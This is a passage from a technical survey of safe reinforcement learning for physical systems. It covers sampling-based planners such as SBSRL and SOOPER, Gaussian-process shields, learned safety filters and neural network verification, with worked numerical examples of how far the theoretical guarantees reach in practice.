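Model predictive control offers another way to avoid a grid, by checking only the path that the agent is about to take. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, developed this for a simpler problem in which the agent knows its dynamics but not where the obstacles are. A Gaussian process estimates a function that is positive wherever the agent is safe. Their planner, SageMPC, looks for a path that

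- stays where even the lower end of the estimate is positive,
- ends in a known safe set, and
- passes a point where the range of the estimate is at least ε wide.

Each measurement at such a point reduces the remaining uncertainty by a minimum amount, so the agent can take only finitely many. Their number n satisfies

n / (β² γ) ≤ 8 / (ε² ln(1 + 1/s²))

and halving ε therefore roughly quadruples it. When no such point is left, the agent has explored everything that it can safely reach and return from, to an accuracy of ε. This requires a system that can turn back. A pendulum that rotates in only one direction cannot inspect a possible obstacle and then retreat from it.

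In 40 simulated runs across ten random environments, a wheeled robot explored the whole safe area without a violation. These runs used a multiplier of √3 (about 1.7), which is smaller than the theorem requires, as was the one in the pendulum test.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to unknown dynamics, where the agent can no longer be sure of reaching the point it wants to measure. The planner therefore chooses a policy that obeys the constraints and returns to the safe set under every plausible dynamics model, and that reaches a sufficiently uncertain state under at least one. If the agent reaches that state, it learns something from the measurement. If it doesn't, its predictions must have been poor at some point on the way, and it has a measurement from that point too.

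With high probability, the resulting algorithm, SageDynX, keeps every state within the constraints throughout a single run without resets. After a finite time, it finds a policy that is nearly optimal over a fixed planning horizon among the safe policies it can reach without crossing an unsafe gap. The theorem assumes that the noise has a known bound and that the agent already knows the dynamics inside the safe set quite accurately.

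For a common smooth kernel, the number of measurements needed is at most of order

(1/ε²) (ln(1/ε))^(2d)

for d state dimensions. Prajapat and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better than an exponent of d/2 in place of 2d. For a six-dimensional drone and ε = 0.1, leaving out constants, the upper bound is about 2.2 million and the lower bound about 1,200, so the true requirement is still quite uncertain.

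In simulations of a drone with aerodynamic disturbances and a racing car, with ten random seeds each, SageDynX had about a tenth of the cumulative tracking error of two alternatives, measured relative to an agent that knew the dynamics. One alternative did no learning, and the other explored first and then optimised. Calculating each control sequence for the car took about 32 milliseconds, fast enough for real use. SageDynX achieves this speed by checking a finite sample of dynamics drawn from the Gaussian process instead of the whole set, and by considering only simple policies.

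### Sampling the plausible dynamics

Both planners address constraints that must hold at every step. ActSafe, introduced by Yarden As and colleagues in 2025, instead limits expected total cost. It first spends some runs collecting information, while keeping a pessimistic estimate of the cost within the limit, and then switches to maximising reward. Prajapat and colleagues note that it needs resets between runs. Its theory uses the worst plausible dynamics, but implementations of such methods approximate the worst case with heuristics and, according to *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, thereby lose the original guarantee.

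That paper's own method, SBSRL, replaces the worst case with a finite sample from the start and proves its theorem for that sample. Before learning begins, it draws M complete functions from the Gaussian process, each a possible version of the dynamics. If at least one is close enough to the true dynamics, a policy that is safe under all M by a small margin is also safe on the real system, even if the agent doesn't know which function is the close one.

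After every run, SBSRL *clips* each sampled function to the latest confidence set. Suppose a sample has the car braking at 3.2 m/s², the true rate is 4.3 and the confidence set now ranges from 4 to 5. Clipping moves the sample to 4 and reduces its error from 1.1 to 0.3. As long as the range contains the true value, clipping never moves a sample further from it, so a sample that was close at the start remains close.

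SBSRL then chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under the mean prediction μ, subject to two conditions:

J_C(π, f_m) ≤ d_C − Δ for each of the M samples

J_σ(π, μ) ≥ e

The first condition is the cost limit with a safety margin Δ, called the *tightening*. The second is an *exploration constraint*, which requires the standard deviations along the predicted path to add up to at least e, so that the agent visits states it can learn from. Other methods add an uncertainty bonus to the reward, and the designer has to tune the bonus's weight. Here the agent can pursue reward alone whenever the resulting path is informative enough. When no policy meets both conditions, learning ends, and the agent keeps the best policy that meets the first.

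The first theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the agent runs has an expected cost within the limit. One δ accounts for the chance that the true model lies outside the confidence set, and the other for the chance that no sample is close enough. The theorem bounds only the average cost, so a single run can still exceed the limit.

The second theorem states that learning ends after finitely many runs and that the final policy's reward is within ε of the best available. The comparison includes only policies that stay far enough from the limit and that the agent can reach without going through unsafe ones.

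### What the theorem requires

The tightening has to cover the difference in cost between the true dynamics and the closest sample. If that sample is within ζ of the truth in every dimension, at every state and action, then

Δ = ζ √d T² C / s

is enough, where T is the number of steps in a run, C the largest cost per step and s the standard deviation of the random noise in the dynamics. To see where this comes from, consider one step. An error of at most ζ√d shifts the distribution of the next state by a fraction ζ√d/s of the noise. It can therefore change the expected cost of the rest of the run by at most that fraction of TC, the largest possible total. Over T steps, these changes add up to the formula. More noise makes the tightening smaller, because random variation then hides more of the model's error.

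With four state dimensions, runs of 100 steps, a largest cost of 1 and noise of 0.1, Δ is 200,000 ζ. To keep Δ down to 5, one sample must be within 0.000025 of the truth everywhere. The number of samples that makes this likely is

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p), with p = exp(−d (B²/2 + φ(ζ)))

where φ(ζ) grows as it becomes rarer for a random function to stay within ζ of the prior guess.

A sample is unlikely to be that close even at a single state and action. If the prior standard deviation is 1 and the prior mean is exactly right, a random function falls within 0.000025 of the truth in one dimension with a probability of about 0.00002. For all four dimensions the probability is about 1.6 × 10^-19, so the agent needs more than 10^19 samples to be 95% sure of having one this close. Being close at every state and action requires far more samples. A larger Δ reduces the number but rules out more policies,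 and Δ must be smaller than the margin by which the initial safe policy stays below the limit.

The second theorem is similarly demanding. For the same system, with β = 5 and ε = 5, the threshold e is 0.0005 for a whole run of 100 steps. If the information gain is 10, the proof's upper limit on the number of runs is about 10^20.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* says that the required number of samples can be large, but reports that far fewer were enough to find safe policies in practice. Its experiments used 30 samples. It also treats e as a setting to tune, because the theoretical value is hard to estimate.

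### The pendulum and cart-pole tests

In the first test, a motor had to swing up a pendulum without letting it rotate too fast. In the second, a cart had to swing up a pole without moving too far from the centre of its track. Across five random seeds, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every training run and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked only the mean prediction broke the limit in both tasks. Little else differed between the two versions, so this is good evidence that the spread of the samples matters.

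SBSRL also learned the pendulum task faster than two versions of ActSafe that explored for three and five runs before optimizing for reward. The exploration constraint made little difference in SBSRL's first run, because the most rewarding policy already led to unfamiliar states. If the constraint's threshold is too high, no policy can meet it and the constraint soon stops applying. A threshold that is too low makes the agent collect information for longer than necessary.

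Besides the number of samples, these experiments differ from the theorem in two ways. The planner penalises violations instead of ruling them out, and the main results use a sampling method that needs less computation but draws each predicted step independently instead of following one function through the whole run. Independent draws can make the predictions look more certain than they are. Suppose a car's braking rate is a fixed but unknown number between 4 and 5 m/s², so it needs between 10 and 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s. If the program draws a new rate every tenth of a second, the high and low values largely cancel out, and nearly all simulated stops take between 10.7 and 11.5 m. If the true rate is 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 m, and the agent underestimates the danger.

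In a direct comparison on these two tasks, there were no violations with the shortcut or with functions drawn once and then clipped, as in the theorem. A third version, which drew new functions after each run, had small violations on the cart-pole.

### From Gaussian processes to neural ensembles

Exact Gaussian processes, like other kernel methods, scale poorly to large datasets and high-dimensional states. Their computation grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so 25,000 measurements take on the order of 10^13 operations. An ensemble of neural networks can handle more data and more dimensions. Each network learns to predict the next state, and the disagreement among their predictions replaces σ.

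The neural version of SBSRL uses five networks to model the dynamics. A cost critic takes a network's index as an extra input and estimates the future cost under that network's dynamics. The policy must meet the cost limit under all five. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls this version an empirical heuristic to which the theorems do not apply. The theorem needs at least one sample close to the true dynamics, and nothing ensures that any of the five networks is. The cost critic also reintroduces the errors of neural value functions.

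The researchers tested the method on a remote-controlled racing car that had to drive around a stack of tyres to a goal. The controller acted 60 times a second. Its input was 45 numbers, which included recent history because measurements and controls arrive with a delay. A cautious policy first collected 25,000 steps of real driving, about seven minutes. The agent then learned for 75 runs, and the researchers repeated the experiment three times.

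The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the limit allowed light contact with the tyres. In three repetitions, SBSRL kept the average cost within the limit throughout and earned more reward than the policy it started from. A version that averaged the critic's estimates over the networks had higher costs during training. Safety here meant avoiding hard collisions, and SBSRL had already learned from safely collected data.

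The neural version also stayed within the limit in five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot, with 25 training runs each. A standard model-based method without a safety margin broke the limit in some of them. SBSRL earned more reward than SOOPER, a safe method that relies on a fallback policy.

### When ensembles are too confident

A model is *calibrated* if its ranges contain the true value as often as they should. A Gaussian process is calibrated if the assumptions about the kernel, B and the noise hold, but for an ensemble, calibration itself has to be assumed.

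Five networks would be a small sample even if they were perfectly calibrated. If the true dynamics were like a sixth random draw from the same distribution, each of the six would be equally likely to give the highest cost for a policy chosen beforehand. The true cost would then exceed all five estimates with probability one in six. With 30 networks, the probability would be one in 31. Optimisation makes this worse, because the agent looks for policies that happen to appear safe under its particular networks. In a cart-pole test, five networks were enough to stay within the limit, and larger ensembles left a wider margin but earned slightly less reward.

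In practice, the networks also vary less than independent draws would, because they share their data and usually their design. They can therefore all make the same mistake. If they have learned only from stops on a dry road, all five may predict a deceleration of about 4.5 m/s² on a wet road, where the true rate is 2.5 m/s². The agent then allows 11 m for a stop that takes 20 m. A Gaussian process with a suitable kernel would return to its prior range of 2.5 to 5 m/s² on the wet road if wetness is one of its inputs, but would otherwise be just as wrong.

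The ensembles of cost critics described earlier were overconfident in this way too. Ensembles that predict dynamics seem most prone to this at the start of learning. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* cites the ActSafe work's observation that networks trained from scratch are usually poorly calibrated, so it trains its ensembles on recorded data first. Its experiments show that disagreement between networks is useful for avoiding danger. They measured costs and rewards, but did not test how often the true next state fell within the ensemble's range. An engineer can measure this on fresh data and widen the ranges accordingly, which is the idea behind conformal prediction.

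### How errors grow over a long simulation

A model can be accurate for one step and still be far off after fifty, because each predicted state is the starting point for the next prediction. Prajapat and colleagues give a bound for their setting. If each step adds an error of at most ε, and the dynamics under the policy multiply the distance between two states by at most L, the predicted and true states after h steps differ by at most

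ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^(h−1))

With an error of 1 mm per step, the difference after 50 steps is at most 1 cm if L is 0.9, 5 cm if L is 1, and 1.2 m if L is 1.1. A policy that steers back towards its planned path reduces L, which makes long predictions more reliable. Random noise also adds to ε.

When L is above 1, the bound on SageDynX's learning time grows exponentially with the length of the plan. SBSRL's constraint tightening grows only with T², because its proof relies on Gaussian noise to blur the difference between two nearby states. For more general noise, the number of runs SBSRL needs would also grow exponentially with the length of each run.

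Ensembles have no comparable bound. Training usually tests each network's predictions one step ahead, so the networks' uncertainty estimates can be well calibrated for a single step but overconfident over a whole run. Much of the earlier research on learned models for expected-cost constraints, including a 2021 method by Zanger and colleagues, aimed to reduce violations in experiments, while theorems mostly covered small tabular problems.

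A common remedy is to simulate only short stretches, starting from states the agent has visited, and to let a critic estimate the cost after that. For the car, an error of 0.1 m/s² in the braking rate causes a position error of 5 cm after one second of simulation, compared with 80 cm after four seconds. But one second is too short to reveal the collision that awaits the car with weak brakes at 19 m, so whether the agent detects it again depends on the critic.

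## Safety filters and fallback policies

The planners in the previous section accept only policies that are safe under all the dynamics treated as plausible. A *safety filter* instead checks each action a policy chooses, so the learned policy can be any neural network trained to maximize reward. The safety guarantee depends on the filter and on a *fallback policy*, a cautious policy that is already trusted.

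At each step,

1. the learned policy proposes an action,
2. the filter predicts where that action could lead and tests whether the fallback policy would keep the agent safe from there, and
3. the agent executes the action if it passes the test, and otherwise follows the fallback policy.

For the car, the fallback can be full braking. Suppose an engineer knows only that the brakes can slow the car by at least 2.5 m/s², and the agent holds each action for 0.2 seconds. At 10 m/s, the car then needs at most 20 m to stop. If it is 25 m from the wall, coasting for one step leaves 23 m, so the filter allows it. At 21 m, coasting would leave only 19 m, so the agent brakes, regardless of how much reward the network predicts for coasting.

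### Why one test per step is enough

Suppose the fallback can keep the agent safe from its current state. If the proposed action passes the test, the fallback also works from the next state, because that is what the test checks. If the action fails, the agent takes the fallback's action instead, and the fallback can continue from the next state. By induction, if the fallback works from the starting state, it works at every later step, and the agent never violates the constraint.

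The argument makes no assumption about the learned policy, so it holds even if the network is untrained or badly wrong. But the filter's predictions must include whatever actually happens, and the filter must correctly judge whether the fallback works from the predicted states. Both conditions are easy to meet for a car with a known minimum braking rate and much harder for a walking robot.

The test also depends on the choice of fallback. A viable state can fail it, because the test checks only whether this particular policy would keep the agent safe. If the fallback pressed the brakes at half strength, the agent would need 40 m to stop from 10 m/s with the weakest brakes, and it would have to start braking 20 m earlier than necessary.

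### Early shields and recovery policies

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) call such a filter a *shield*. They use a simplified model of the environment and a safety rule written in formal logic to calculate in advance which actions are safe in each state. If the model is right, the shield blocks every unsafe action. Model predictive shielding, a later method, instead simulates a fallback controller while the agent is running. This method assumes known and deterministic dynamics, as Goodall (2026) points out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*.

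*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2021) does not require a given model. Its agent learns a critic that estimates the probability of a future constraint violation, starting from recorded data that include violations. When the estimate for a proposed action exceeds a threshold, a separately trained recovery policy takes over. Because the critic and the recovery policy are both neural networks, the induction no longer guarantees safety. The critic may allow an action that leads to a state where the recovery policy fails.

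### When SOOPER switches to the fallback

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that combines a trusted fallback policy with a learned dynamics model and limits expected total cost. The fallback comes from a simulator or recorded data, and it must satisfy the cost limit under all dynamics that are plausible at the start. It can usually do the task already, but slowly.

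To test an action, SOOPER needs an upper bound on the cost of taking it and then following the fallback. Instead of searching for the worst plausible dynamics, SOOPER simulates the model's mean prediction and adds a penalty wherever the model is uncertain:

Q(s, a) = E[sum of γ^t (c_t + λ |σ_t|)]

Here c_t is the cost at simulated step t, |σ_t| is the size of the model's uncertainty at that step, and λ is a penalty factor. Wendl and colleagues prove that if λ is large enough, this pessimistic cost is at least as high as the cost under any plausible dynamics.

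The agent also keeps a running count of the discounted cost it has incurred in the present run. At step t it executes the proposed action only if

cost so far + γ^t Q(s_t, a_t) < d

and otherwise switches to the fallback for the rest of the run. Suppose the limit d is 25, the run has cost 10 so far, and discounting is negligible. An action with a pessimistic cost of 12 passes, and one with a pessimistic cost of 16 triggers the switch. The backward value function described earlier uses the average past cost of all runs that reach a state. SOOPER uses the actual cost of this run, so an unlucky start makes the agent more careful.

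Theorem 1 of the paper states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost is within the limit in every training run. It assumes that the confidence set contains the true dynamics, that the noise is Gaussian, and that the dynamics, rewards and costs change smoothly at known rates. The proof follows the induction above but replaces "the fallback works" with "switching to the fallback now keeps the expected total cost within the limit".

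### How large the penalty has to be

The theorem requires a penalty factor of

λ = C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √n) β / s

for n state dimensions and noise with standard deviation s, where β sets the width of the confidence set. C is the largest cost per step or a bound on the Gaussian process kernel, whichever is larger. As with SBSRL's tightening, more noise allows a smaller penalty. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because a model error can change all the cost that follows.

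With C = 1, γ = 0.99, four dimensions, β = 2 and noise of 0.1, the factor is

99 × 3 × 2 / 0.1 = 5,940

A model uncertainty of 0.001 then adds about 6 per step to a cost that is never above 1. If the uncertainty is the same throughout, the penalties add up to 594, while the true discounted cost cannot exceed 100. Every proposed action fails the test, so the agent follows the fallback from the first step.

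The average uncertainty has to be below about 0.000004 to keep the penalties alone under the usual Safety Gym limit, a discounted total of about 2.5. With noise of 0.1, an agent that averaged its measurements would need about 600 million of them at a single state and action to reach that level. A Gaussian process needs fewer because it also learns from nearby points, but the theoretical factor is clearly too large for a real robot.

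Wendl and colleagues treat λ as a tunable setting in their experiments. In a task where a cart has to swing up a pole, they found that larger values kept the cost within the limit without much loss of reward, while smaller values earned somewhat more reward. Tuning λ this way is sensible, but with a smaller λ, Q is no longer proven to be an upper bound.

### Critic errors and repeated risks

Theorem 1 assumes the pessimistic cost is exact. In practice, Q is the output of a neural network after a fixed number of updates, and the model's uncertainty is measured by disagreement within an ensemble. The theorem does not cover errors in that network, so SOOPER still relies on a cost critic.

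However, it uses the critic more safely than most of the methods described earlier. The critic evaluates one fixed policy, so its training targets do not involve choosing the action with the lowest estimate. It learns from simulated runs, which can include as many dangerous states as needed. Its errors also do not add up over a run. If the dynamics are deterministic and the critic never underestimates the cost by more than e, the total cost exceeds the limit d by at most e, because each new test replaces the previous one. In the Lyapunov method described earlier, an error in each state's budget could count once for every step. But e is the largest error, not the average, and the learned policy may choose actions more often when the critic underestimates their cost.

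The proof also has a gap when outcomes are random. Suppose the fallback incurs no cost on a dry road, but every fast stretch has a 50% chance of ending on ice, where even the fallback incurs a cost of 48. The expected cost of a fast stretch is 24, so the filter allows it under a limit of 25. If the car misses the ice, its accumulated cost is still zero, so the filter allows the next fast stretch too. After five stretches, the chance of having hit ice is 97% and the expected cost without discounting is 46.5, even if the model and the critic are perfect.

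The proof bounds the average cost of switching to the fallback at a given step. But the agent switches in the runs that have gone badly and takes further risks in the others. A stricter rule would fix this by deducting the expected cost of each risk from the budget, whether or not the risk went well. Under this rule, the car would have only 1 of its budget of 25 left after one fast stretch and would have to slow down. The proof works if the dynamics are deterministic, or if the noise has little effect on the fallback's future cost.

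### Learning to need the fallback less

A filter can make the learned policy safe but leave it performing poorly. Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 1 per step but triggers the fallback after ten steps, and the fallback earns 0.3 per step from then on. Another route earns 0.8 per step and never triggers the fallback. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 36.7 for the shortcut and 80 for the other route. But if the agent trains in a simulation without the filter, the shortcut appears to return 100, so the agent keeps proposing it even though the filter interrupts it each time.

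SOOPER avoids this by ending a simulated run wherever the filter would step in. The agent then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback would earn from there. In the example, this gives the shortcut a value of at most 36.7, so the agent learns to prefer the third route. The simulated problem no longer has a separate cost constraint, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it.

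Wendl and colleagues tested this by removing the early endings. Costs then stayed high in the cart-pole task and a simulated car race, and the agent did not reach the best safe performance. With the early endings, costs fell and the fallback took over less often as training went on.

The agent also has to find out which actions are safer than the filter assumes, so SOOPER adds a bonus to the reward in states where the model is uncertain. As data arrive, the penalties shrink and more actions pass the test. In the cart-pole task, a medium-sized bonus gave the smallest total loss of reward, because the agent explored too little with no bonus and too much with a very large one.

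A second theorem bounds the regret over N runs. Apart from constants, it is at most

Γ^(7/2) √N

where Γ is the largest possible information gain. Since the best policy is itself safe, the filter should interrupt it less as the model improves. Earlier methods such as ActSafe guarantee only that the final policy is good, so they may earn very little while they explore. The SOOPER bound covers the whole of training, but it is loose. If Γ stayed at 10, the first factor would be about 3,200, and the bound would still allow a loss of 3.2 per run after a million runs. In fact Γ grows slowly with N, which makes the bound larger.

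The regret theorem also requires the fallback to choose its actions with some randomness. The agent cannot safely try the best policy's actions while the filter rejects them, so it has to learn about them from the fallback's occasional random actions. Engineers may be reluctant to randomize a policy meant to keep the system safe.

### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

The simulated tests covered five tasks, including a walking humanoid and a Safety Gym navigation task. Wendl and colleagues trained each fallback in a simulator whose physics differed from the task's, for example in pole length or friction. They then trained SOOPER under the true dynamics, with five random seeds per task. The highest average cost at any point in training stayed within the limit in all five tasks. Where competing methods also met the limit, SOOPER earned about as much reward or more.

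SOOPER also kept costs within the limit in a cart-pole task where the agent's only input was three small greyscale images at a time, and in a navigation task where the fallback policy was learned from two million recorded steps. Costs also stayed within the limit when random disturbances changed every action by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, although the fallback policies had been trained without such noise and the theorem covers only Gaussian noise.

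SOOPER learned to drive a real remote-controlled racing car to a goal behind three tyres, a task much like SBSRL's. The cost again measured the energy of collisions, plus 1 for every step outside the arena. The fallback policy came from a simulator based on the equations of motion. In five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the fallback's reward and kept the average cost within the limit throughout training. It also stayed within the limit in a second experiment, which used a fallback trained on 25,000 steps of real driving.

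These are good results for learning on a real machine, and they do not show the repeated risks described above. But they are average costs, and the settings differ from those in the theorem.

### A shield based on Gaussian processes

Goodall studies constraints that must hold at every step, such as keeping a pole from falling. The fallback is a linear controller, which sets the motor force in proportion to the distance from a balanced position. It has an *invariant set*, a region that the system never leaves while the fallback is in control.

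The shield simulates one step of the proposed action, followed by N steps of the fallback policy. A Gaussian process predicts the mean and spread of the state after each step, and the shield draws an ellipsoid around the mean that should contain nearly all possible outcomes. The action passes if every ellipsoid lies within the safe region and the last one lies within the invariant set.

For a simple limit, the check only requires adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the predicted value. Suppose a cart must stay within 2.4 m of the centre, its predicted position is 1.8 m, and the tolerated risk is 0.01%, which corresponds to 3.7 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 0.1 m, the ellipsoid reaches 2.17 m and the action passes. If it is 0.2 m, the ellipsoid reaches 2.54 m and the fallback takes over. A shield that used random simulation instead would need about 30,000 runs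 without a failure at every step to be 95% confident that the risk is below 0.01%.

The safety guarantee comes from adding up the risk tolerated at each step. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state dimensions, the tolerance is 0.0001 per step and a run lasts 1,000 steps, so the total risk is at most 10% and the stated safety probability is at least 90%. This assumes that the Gaussian process is calibrated and that the predicted distributions are close to Gaussian. It also counts the whole recovery as one risk, although the shield calculates a separate ellipsoid for each step. For a recovery of 100 steps, the chance of leaving at least one ellipsoid could be as high as 1%. Adding up a 1% risk over 1,000 steps gives a total above 100%, so the bound is no longer useful.

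The fallback and its invariant set require considerable prior knowledge. For Hopper, Goodall designed the fallback controller from a linear approximation of the simulator's dynamics. An engineer with only the physical robot would need another source for this approximation.

The shielded agent had no violations in any of ten tasks at the end of training, but it had some earlier because the Gaussian process was not yet calibrated. The shield is therefore safe only once the model has enough data, which must come from safe starting experience or from failures.

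### Learning the filter itself

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, a method that trains a safety filter without needing a trusted fallback policy. Starting from a definition of failure and some initial data, it trains an ensemble of dynamics models and then trains the filter inside that ensemble, where failures do no harm.

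The filter treats uncertainty like a failure. At each simulated step it receives a reward of 1 if the state is safe and the ensemble's uncertainty is below a threshold. Otherwise it receives −1/(1 − γ) and the run ends. A run that fails after T successful steps therefore has a value of

(1 − 2γ^T) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, a value of 0 corresponds to about 69 steps before failure, and a value of 90 to about 298. If the filter's value function were exact rather than a neural estimate, this conversion would give a lower bound on the average time to failure.

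In each state, the filter draws one straight boundary through the space of actions. If the proposed action is on the wrong side, the agent takes the nearest allowed one. For the car, if −1 is full braking and 1 is full acceleration, the boundary is a single number. Far from the wall, the filter might allow everything up to 0.8, and close to it only −0.6 or below, which means braking at 60% or more. A straight boundary is exact if an action's effect on the next state is proportional to the action's size, and approximate otherwise.

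A filter that always applied full braking would be safe but useless, so the training also penalises boundaries that exclude many actions. Once the filter passes an evaluation in the model, the learned policy acts in the real environment with the filter restricting its actions. The new data reduce the ensemble's uncertainty in more places, so the next filter can be less strict.

Eisele and colleagues tested their method on a cart-pole task with a goal and on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot. They report at least 100 times fewer failures during training than with established safe methods, and equal or better task performance.

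Dyna-SAuR has no formal guarantee. Eisele and colleagues state that safety carries over to the real environment only to the extent that the model is accurate wherever its uncertainty is low. If the ensemble is overconfident on a wet road, as in the earlier example, the filter lets the car drive too fast. The robot is also unprotected while it collects the initial data, because the filter does not exist yet.

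*Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2021) takes an approach closer to a proof. Its method, CRABS, starts from a policy that is safe but earns almost no reward, and trains the policy, an ensemble of dynamics models and a barrier function h together. The function h must be positive at the starting states and negative at every unsafe state. From any state where h is positive, the policy must lead to another such state under all the plausible dynamics. If these conditions hold and the true dynamics are among the plausible ones, then by induction the policy never reaches an unsafe state.

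The last condition is difficult to check because it covers infinitely many states. CRABS searches for the state that breaks it most badly, then adjusts h and the policy to fix the problem. The search can't prove that no such states remain, so the certificate's reliability depends on how good the search is. In tests on simple systems with two to four state dimensions, CRABS had no safety violations during training, while earlier methods had hundreds before reaching a decent reward. Finding the worst state is much harder for a walking robot with 17 state dimensions than for these systems.

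### What a policy learns behind a filter

When the filter replaces an action, the agent has to decide which action to learn from. Suppose the network proposes accelerating 21 m from the wall, the filter brakes, and the car stops safely. If the agent records the safe stop as the result of accelerating, it learns that accelerating there is harmless. It will propose the same action again, and without the filter the car would crash.

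The methods differ in how they account for the filter during training. SOOPER ends the simulated run, as described above. Dyna-SAuR trains the policy to maximise the reward it earns with the filter switched on. *Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL* lets a reward-seeking learner explore freely while a separate "guardian" corrects its actions, and also builds the guardian into the value updates. Goodall trains the policy in the learned model without the shield, but ends a simulated run at the first violation, so the agent earns no further reward.

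Ending an episode early discourages violations but does not rule them out. In a task where a car has to climb out of a valley without hitting a wall behind it, Goodall's final policy was unsafe on its own, and only the shield prevented violations. Removing the shield to save computing time would lose the safety measured in the tests, so it has to stay in the finished system unless someone checks the policy separately.

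### What excess caution costs

The tests of the Gaussian process shield show how much a filter can reduce reward. The table gives the average reward in four of the tasks, with the measured probability of staying safe in brackets. DMPS is an extension of model predictive shielding that uses the exact dynamics, and it ran without noise or disturbances.

| Task | Gaussian process shield | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
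|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole while moving at a set speed | 31 (1.00) | 65 (1.00) | 152 (0.98) | 171 (0.81) |
| Drive out of a valley | 91 (1.00) | 81 (1.00) | −30 (0.995) | 73 (0.88) |
| Get past an awkward obstacle | 23 (1.00) | 20 (1.00) | 15 (0.94) | 34 (0.00) |
| Hopper | 1,000 (1.00) | 1,000 (1.00) | 1,005 (0.98) | 624 (0.00) |

In the valley, the shield did not reduce the reward, and the agent earned more than any of the others. In the moving pole task, it earned about a fifth as much reward as CPO, which failed in 2% of cases. Whether the lower reward is acceptable depends on how serious a failure would be. DMPS earned twice as much as the Gaussian process shield in this task, but with only five training runs each, the difference is within the likely error. Even with exact knowledge of the dynamics, the agent earned far less than CPO, so model uncertainty can explain only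 part of the loss. The rest probably comes from the linear fallback, which can recover the pole only from a limited range of positions.

A better fallback can also speed up learning. Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal in a navigation task and compared SOOPER, whose fallback could already reach the larger goal, with SAILR, an earlier method whose fallback only braked. Both satisfied the constraint, but SAILR learned more slowly. The two methods also use different switching rules, so the fallback may not explain the whole difference. When the learned policy started from scratch, neither method succeeded within 200 runs, even though SOOPER's filter still had the good fallback. Most of the benefit in this task therefore came from using the fallback as a starting point for learning.

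Hopper is the extreme case. The shield rejected the learned policy's action at all 1,000 steps, so the linear controller controlled the robot throughout. It kept the robot upright and earned the full reward of 1 per step for not falling, but the robot never hopped. Goodall attributes this to the small invariant set and considers it an open problem to find larger ones for robots that make and break contact with the ground.

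## Checking a trained policy with a learned model

A safety filter uses computing time at every step and can reduce reward, so an engineer may prefer to check the policy once and run it without a filter. Test runs cover only the starting states the engineer tries. But a trained network is a fixed formula, so a program can calculate bounds on its output for a range of inputs at once.

### Bounding a network's output

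Suppose a tiny network sets a car's brake pressure y from its speed above a target, x m/s:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) + 0.5

A *ReLU* unit, a common building block of neural networks, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The engineer wants to prove that the car brakes (y > 0) whenever x is between 0 and 2.

*Interval propagation* follows the range of possible values through the network, one operation at a time:

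- The first unit's input is between 0 and 2, so its output is too.
- The second unit's input is between −1 and 1, so its output is between 0 and 1.
- The lowest possible y is therefore 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, and the highest is 2 − 0 + 0.5 = 2.5.

The true range is 0.5 to 1.5, so these bounds are valid but too loose to prove that the car brakes. The lower bound combines an output of 0 from the first unit, which requires x = 0, with an output of 1 from the second, which requires x = 2. In a deep network, this looseness can build up from layer to layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) found in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that interval bounds can be quite weak for ordinary networks, but that a network can be trained to make them tight.

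A verifier called CROWN gets better bounds by keeping track of how each unit depends on x. For x between 0 and 2, the second unit's output is never above the line x/2, which joins the two ends of its graph. Therefore

y ≥ x − x/2 + 0.5 = x/2 + 0.5 ≥ 0.5

and the car always brakes. For the upper bound, the second unit's output is never below α(x − 1), for any slope α from 0 to 1. A slope of 0 gives y ≤ 2.5 and a slope of 1 gives y ≤ 1.5, which is exact. The program searches for the best slope for each unit.

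Larger networks usually need a further step, *branch and bound*. The verifier treats positive and negative inputs to a unit as separate cases, since the unit is exactly linear in each. With 30 undecided units there could be a billion cases, so it splits only where the bounds are inconclusive. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a fast way to use the condition that defines each case. When x is below 1, the network above reduces to y = x + 0.5, but if the calculation still allows x up to 2, the upper bound is 2.5. Since x − 1 is negative in this case, subtracting β(x − 1) for any β ≥ 0 can only raise the expression, so the maximum of the new expression is still a valid upper bound. With β = 1, that bound is 1.5. The method was up to a thousand times faster than solving a linear program for every case.

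The combined tool, α,β-CROWN, placed first of 13 in the 2026 competition for such verifiers, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. They still call neural network verification an open problem. They also note that many algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results, so an output extremely close to a limit may fall on either side of it.

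### Proofs over many steps

A bound on brake pressure alone does not show that the car stops in time, because stopping also depends on the dynamics. If the dynamics model is also a neural network, a program can connect it to the policy and repeat the pair K times to form one deep network that maps a starting state to the predicted state K steps later. The verifier calculates a region containing all the predicted states at each step, and the policy is safe in the model if none of these regions overlaps the unsafe states.

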